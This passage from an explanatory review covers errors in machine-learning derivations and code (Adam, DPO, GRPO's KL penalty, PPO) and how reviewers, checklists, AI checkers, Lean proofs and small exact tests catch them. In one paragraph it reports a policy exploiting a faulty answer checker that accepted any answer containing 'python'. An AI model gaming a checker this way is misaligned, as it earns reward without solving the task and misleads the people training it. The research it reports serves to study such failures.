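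DPO and IPO use the log ratio between the policy and the reference, which comes from the RLHF objective. ORPO uses the odds of a response instead, and its loss doesn't come from that objective. Its win rate on ArenaHard was still 20.9%, compared with DPO's 19.0%, a difference within the margin of error. The log ratio therefore does not seem to explain DPO's success on these tests, although it may affect how far a policy moves from its reference. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pairwise losses do better because they don't waste the network's capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down. The experiments used fixed datasets and mostly used language models as judges.

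### When an error costs little

Research on faulty answer checkers suggests why training can survive a wrong update. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors. Suppose a checker rewards wrong answers with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b, whatever else the answers contain. The average reward is then

a + (1 − a − b) · r

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the group's average reward removes the constant a. The expected update is the correct one multiplied by 1 − a − b, before any division by the standard deviation. If the factor is positive, training is slower but still goes in the right direction. A coin toss makes it zero.

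In one reviewed study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, so the average factor on the reward was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so a positive factor does not guarantee success. Errors that a model can exploit are worse. When a checker for arithmetic problems accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

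The harm from a flawed derivation seems to depend less on how badly the proof fails than on whether the update still points in roughly the right direction in the situations that training reaches. Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO changes the size of each question's update but not its direction. The swapped KL penalty has almost the same gradient as the intended one while the policy stays near the reference. By contrast, K1 in the loss gives an average penalty gradient of zero, and K3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference. The counterexample for Adam and Nota and Thomas's example of a policy that gets steadily worse also involve updates in the wrong direction.

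### Derivations as a source of ideas

A researcher could reply that a derivation only has to suggest a good method, and that experiments should decide whether to keep it. Lipton and Steinhardt take a related objection seriously. Some readers of their drafts argued that a faster, messier research process may make more progress, just as training on noisy gradients often converges faster than training on exact ones. For example, the breakthrough paper on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, combined several techniques without testing each one separately. Some of the techniques later proved unnecessary, but testing them all first might not have been worth the delay.

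Several of these methods work well despite flaws in their derivations. Adam is useful without its convergence theorem, and DPO's derivation led to a simple loss that works well even on networks too limited to satisfy the derivation's assumptions. Restoring the missing factor in discounted policy gradients can even make them perform worse. If reviewers had rejected every method whose derivation had a gap, the field would have lost some of its most useful tools.

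Good results are evidence for a method only under the conditions that researchers tested. The shaping method passed its original tests because they used only good advice, but its theorem was supposed to protect agents from bad advice. K3 did well on mathematics, where the policy stayed close to its reference, but made little progress when a small model had to imitate a much larger one. DPO often improves instruction following, yet in Razin and colleagues' experiments it made models refuse fewer unsafe prompts. People usually want a guarantee for situations they haven't tested, so good benchmark scores cannot replace it.

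Crediting a result to the wrong theory can also misdirect later research. Q-Prop's success encouraged work on better action-dependent baselines, although the baseline was not the source of the gain. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest testing an explanation by asking whether its authors would trust it to predict results or to build a working system. Q-Prop's explanation fails this test because it wrongly predicts that the gain will remain when both terms have the same scale. Tang and Munos's analysis of K3 passes because it correctly predicted where policies would settle on small problems. The evidence that clipping explains the coin-toss gains is mixed. Shao and colleagues saw no comparable improvement without clipping, but Chen and colleagues did.

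## Which review practices catch these errors

Researchers usually found these errors one to five years after publication, by redoing the mathematics, reading the code or working through a tiny example. In another case, from RLHF, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) gave a formula for the KL divergence between a model and its best-of-n version, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that the formula is actually a loose upper bound, and they credit the correction to Beirami and colleagues and to Mroueh.

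The delays below are differences between the calendar years of the first versions.

| Error | First version | Who found it | How | Years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's convergence theorem | 2014 | Reddi and colleagues | Reading the proof, counterexample | 4 |
| Guarantee for shaping from advice | 2015 | Behboudian and colleagues | Redoing the sum, 2 × 2 grid | 5 |
| Gradient claims for A3C and ACKTR | 2016, 2017 | Nota and Thomas | Re-derivation, reading pseudocode and code | 3, 2 |
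| Q-Prop's uneven rescaling | 2016 | Tucker and colleagues | Measuring variance, reading the code | 2 |
| Bugs in Grathwohl and colleagues' comparison | 2017 | Tucker and colleagues | Reading the code | 1 |
| Credit given to PPO's clipping | 2017 | Engstrom and colleagues | Comparing code with paper, switching parts off | 3 |
| AMSGrad's proof | 2018 | Phuong and Phong | Re-derivation, small numerical run | 1 |
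| Best-of-n formula | 2020 | Beirami and colleagues, Mroueh | Re-derivation | 4 |
| DPO's optimum for limited networks | 2023 | Gopalan and colleagues | Re-derivation, three-response example | 2 |
| Gradient of GRPO's KL penalty | 2024 | Tang and Munos, Zhang and colleagues | Re-derivation, 100-response problems | 1 |
| GRPO's length division | 2024 | Liu, Chen and colleagues | Re-derivation, reading the code | 1 |

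Nine of the eleven papers passed peer review at a major conference, and the AMSGrad paper won a best-paper award. The other two, on PPO and GRPO, appeared as preprints. Reviewers could see the faulty lines in the Adam, AMSGrad and shaping proofs. They had almost no chance of catching the Q-Prop error, because the uneven division was in the code and not in the paper. Thomas had explained the missing discount factor in 2014, before the A3C and ACKTR papers, so their reviewers could have known about it.

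The table covers only errors that somebody found, so it can't show how many each practice misses. Researchers measure that by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Human reviewers

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three altered papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor methodological errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the other two. Training reviewers face to face or with a self-taught course made little difference.

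If three reviewers each caught 29% of the errors independently, together they would catch 64%. The real figure is probably lower because reviewers tend to notice the same conspicuous errors. In this trial, they most often caught biased randomisation, a flawed way of assigning patients to treatments.

Proofs are not necessarily easier to judge than medical studies. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*). The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof.

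Conference reviewers also have little time. They get several weeks, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, but finding and demonstrating a deep flaw often takes much longer. Even at STOC, a theory conference, reviewers rarely check a whole proof, according to Jayaram and colleagues. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that reviewers judge each aspect of a paper less well when they have to judge several at once. Conferences could therefore ask one reviewer to check only the derivation and leave novelty and writing to the others.

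### Author checklists

NeurIPS asks authors to state in a submission checklist whether each theoretical result comes with all its assumptions and a complete and correct proof. Authors who knew that their proof was wrong would presumably have fixed it. Answering may remind authors to state an assumption, but it can't reveal a mistake they haven't noticed.

Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, checked 119 "Yes" answers to checklist questions in 15 NeurIPS papers and found that 86.6% were correct and about 16 were wrong. They then gave GPT-4 the same questions. It disagreed with three quarters of the wrong answers, but its own accuracy was also 86.6%. If every answer was yes or no, half of GPT-4's roughly 24 objections were mistaken.

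NeurIPS tried a similar assistant in 2024 on 234 papers that authors volunteered. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 70% of surveyed authors found it useful. The most common complaints were inaccuracy, in 20 of 52 responses, and excessive strictness, in 14.

A checklist would be more effective against the errors in the table if it required authors to give evidence, such as a description of how they checked that their code computes the gradient of the stated objective.

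### AI checkers

Liu and Shah also wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with a deliberate error, and asked GPT-4 to check them. It found the error in seven. The other six papers did not include a complete proof, so there was no bad step to find and GPT-4 had to identify the claim itself as false. Eight other language models found none of the errors.

Later tests use full-length papers:

- Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged, in a benchmark called SPOT.
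- Xi and colleagues had AI models alter papers from ICML 2025 so that a key claim no longer held.
- Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, tested the system that wrote an official review for each of 22,977 submissions to AAAI-26, a large AI conference.
- Jayaram and colleagues ran Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which authors had used in trials before submitting to STOC and ICML, on the mathematics and computer science proofs in SPOT.
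- Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in recent machine learning preprints.

| Test | Errors to find | Best system's hit rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Shah, 2023 | 13 planted | 54% | Occasional |
| Son and colleagues, May 2025 | 91 confirmed by authors | 21% | 94% of flags matched no confirmed error |
| Xi and colleagues, November 2025 | 713 planted | 39%, with ten guesses per paper | Not measured |
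| Biswas and colleagues, April 2026 | 144 planted errors of correctness | 76% | Not measured |
| Jayaram and colleagues, June 2026 | 29 confirmed errors in proofs or equations | 90% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, November 2026 | 45 planted errors in mathematics | 91% | 67% of mathematical flags on unaltered papers, across several systems |

AI checkers have clearly improved, but the tests are too different to show by how much. The 21% found by OpenAI's o3 covers errors of every kind, including duplicated images. On proofs and equations alone, o3 found 63% when given four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues were testing their own tool, which found 90% of the errors, while the underlying model found 55% with a single request. They also graded more leniently than Son and colleagues, accepting any description logically equivalent to the known error.

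In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, the choice of model made the largest difference, but the instructions also mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11% of the mathematical errors with a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report and 62% with detailed instructions. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes the method behind the STOC trial. The model wrote a review, checked its own findings for mistakes and revised them, then corrected the review a second time. Only asking it to check the proof often produced superficial reviews or reports of errors that didn't exist.

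False alarms take up time because a person has to investigate each one. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. Ten runs would produce about 100 issues to check for one critical error. In their trials, only 56% of STOC respondents and 65% of ICML respondents called the feedback mostly or entirely factual, but over 90% of both groups found it mostly or very helpful. One author wrote that the tool had found "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", and that fixing it required changing or adding seven or eight pages.

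In a survey with 5,834 responses, AAAI's participants similarly rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones, on a five-point scale, for spotting technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors. Only 14% of the reviewers and chairs who responded said that an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper.

Unstated assumptions may be the hardest errors for AI review systems to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting a necessary statement. The best system found 71. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they missed were deletions. A missing assumption in a derivation is similar to these deletions, since every line on the page can look correct.

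A checker is more useful when it supplies a counterexample. In one pure mathematics paper, on Banach spaces, the model underlying Google's tool accepted a false claim, but the full tool constructed a counterexample. A mathematician can check a counterexample directly, without first judging whether the model's objection makes sense.

### What a Lean proof certifies

Lean removes most of the doubt about whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, because a small program checks every step of the proof. Readers must still trust that program and check that the Lean statement matches the one in the paper.

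The original Adam proof would not have passed a check in Lean, because it depends on the step size never increasing, which cannot be proved. Lean would also have rejected the shaping guarantee, which used the initial potential instead of the current one.

A Lean proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, not that the assumptions hold. For DPO, a Lean proof might show that if labellers choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and the policy can be any distribution, then DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. That theorem remains true when a developer trains a network too small to represent the optimum, but it doesn't apply to that network. Whether labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model is an empirical question, which Lean can't check either.

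A Lean proof also doesn't show that separate training code does what the theorem describes. Lean could verify that K3 has the correct average while a program that differentiates K3 gets the wrong gradient. In principle, programmers could write the training code in Lean too and prove that it computes the right gradient. But a real training run also depends on large software libraries, rounded arithmetic and many parallel processors, and proving all of that correct would be an enormous task.

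A theorem's assumptions can also contradict one another. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept the proof even though the theorem applies to no case. One safeguard is to prove that a small example satisfies all the assumptions.

Writing a theorem in Lean forces its author to state every assumption the proof uses. Readers can then compare those assumptions with their own model and data.

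### A small exact test

A much cheaper check is to compare the gradient that the code computes with the exact gradient, on a problem small enough to list every response. Suppose a policy chooses between responses A, B and C. Each has an adjustable score, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The policy currently gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the reference gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The intended KL penalty, before multiplying by β, is

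0.6 · log(0.6/0.2) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.498

A reviewer can find the exact gradient by raising A's score by 0.001, recomputing the penalty and dividing the change by 0.001, which gives 0.360. The reviewer then does the same for B and C.

Next, run the code's own gradient calculation once for each response and average the results, weighting them by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With K1 in the loss, the gradient for A's score is 0.4 if the sampled response is A and −0.6 if it is B or C. The average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0, although it should be 0.360. The full comparison is:

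| | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient of the intended penalty | 0.360 | −0.149 | −0.211 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K2 in the loss | 0.360 | −0.149 | −0.211 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.400 | 0 | −0.400 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.040 | −0.149 | 0.189 |

Only K2 passes. Changing β cannot repair K3 in the loss, because no multiple of 0 equals −0.149. Putting K3 in the reward gives the wrong signs for A and C. C is already too rare, and a small step against this gradient makes it rarer and increases the divergence from the reference.

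The test has no sampling noise because it covers every response, so any difference beyond rounding needs an explanation. The exact gradient has to come from the stated objective, because one calculated from the paper's derivation would repeat any mistake in it.

Other errors need a slightly richer problem:

| What the small problem needs | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| A single choice between responses | Wrong gradient for K1 or K3, or a flipped sign like the one in Ziegler and colleagues' code |
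| Two steps and a discount factor below 1 | Missing outer factor in discounted policy gradients |
| Responses of two tokens | KL penalty that ignores later tokens |
| Responses of different lengths | GRPO's length division |
| Two questions with different success rates, in groups of at least four | GRPO's division by the standard deviation |
| A critic that is deliberately wrong | Q-Prop's uneven rescaling |

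Whether a test of the average gradient catches an error depends on the setup. Q-Prop's code passes with a perfect critic because its average gradient is then correct. With a group size of two or three and answers graded right or wrong, all groups containing both kinds have the same standard deviation, so GRPO's division by it only rescales the update. A tester who allowed for differences in scale would miss the error.

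The same approach works for formulas. Stiennon and colleagues' formula for the best-of-n divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If a model splits its probability equally between two responses, the best of two samples is the better response 75% of the time, so the true divergence is 0.131, but the formula gives 0.193. For the best of 100 samples, the true value is about 0.69 and the formula gives 3.62. The formula is much closer when the model spreads its probability over many responses, which may be why the error was easy to overlook. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study that had checked whether the correct values change the published results.

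A gradient test would not have caught the problems with Adam or DPO. Adam receives correct gradients and then takes bad steps, and DPO's code computes the gradient of the DPO loss exactly. The test should instead run training to the end and compare the result with the best possible policy or parameter value. A repeating sequence of three losses is enough to expose Adam's problem, and three responses with a one-parameter policy are enough to expose DPO's. For DPO, the tester still has to think of restricting the policy. Someone who shares the paper's unstated assumption will probably build it into the test, just as the original shaping experiments used only good advice.

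The test also would not have shown that much of PPO's lead came from unlisted changes in its code, because only full training runs could show that.

### A conference track for refutations

Researchers who find an error in a machine learning paper have few good places to publish a critique. Unlike journals, conferences have no editors who can retract a paper against its authors' wishes. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that the baseline in a paper on a new optimizer was badly tuned. The researcher reported the problem only on Twitter, believing that the field would not value a publication about it. Another critique appeared in a peer-reviewed online journal, but it has about 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises.

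"Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a 'Refutations and Critiques' Track" proposes that the major conferences open such a track, probably starting with a pilot. Submissions would have to address a paper's central claims, methods or assumptions. The criticised authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the original paper. The proposal follows the example of the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS, which the conference created because researchers had too little incentive to publish work of that kind.

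Important refutations can already appear in the main track, and one has won an award, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a special track is still needed because reviewers are often indifferent to critiques or have ties to the criticised work. They would rely on strict standards and a right of reply to prevent trivial or hostile submissions. It is unclear whether any major conference has adopted the proposal. Among existing alternatives, the journal TMLR invites reproducibility studies and the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge holds its own conference, but both are less visible and focus mainly on whether results can be reproduced.

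The track would also give more weight to critiques of influential papers. That is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it would do little to uncover errors in obscure papers.

Critiques can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a paper that disputed the robustness of an image-recognition defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere". Its authors later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Critiques of derivations have contained errors too. Reddi and colleagues' criticism of Adam was correct, but their proof for its replacement was faulty. Nota and Thomas had to replace the proof of their main theorem. Yang and colleagues' argument that DPO needs an extra condition counts only one of the two kinds of label.

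The small counterexamples to Adam and to the usual discounted update remained valid after those corrections. Organisers of a refutations track could therefore ask for a counterexample or a short program whenever the criticism allows one. Reviewers and the criticised researchers could then run it themselves.
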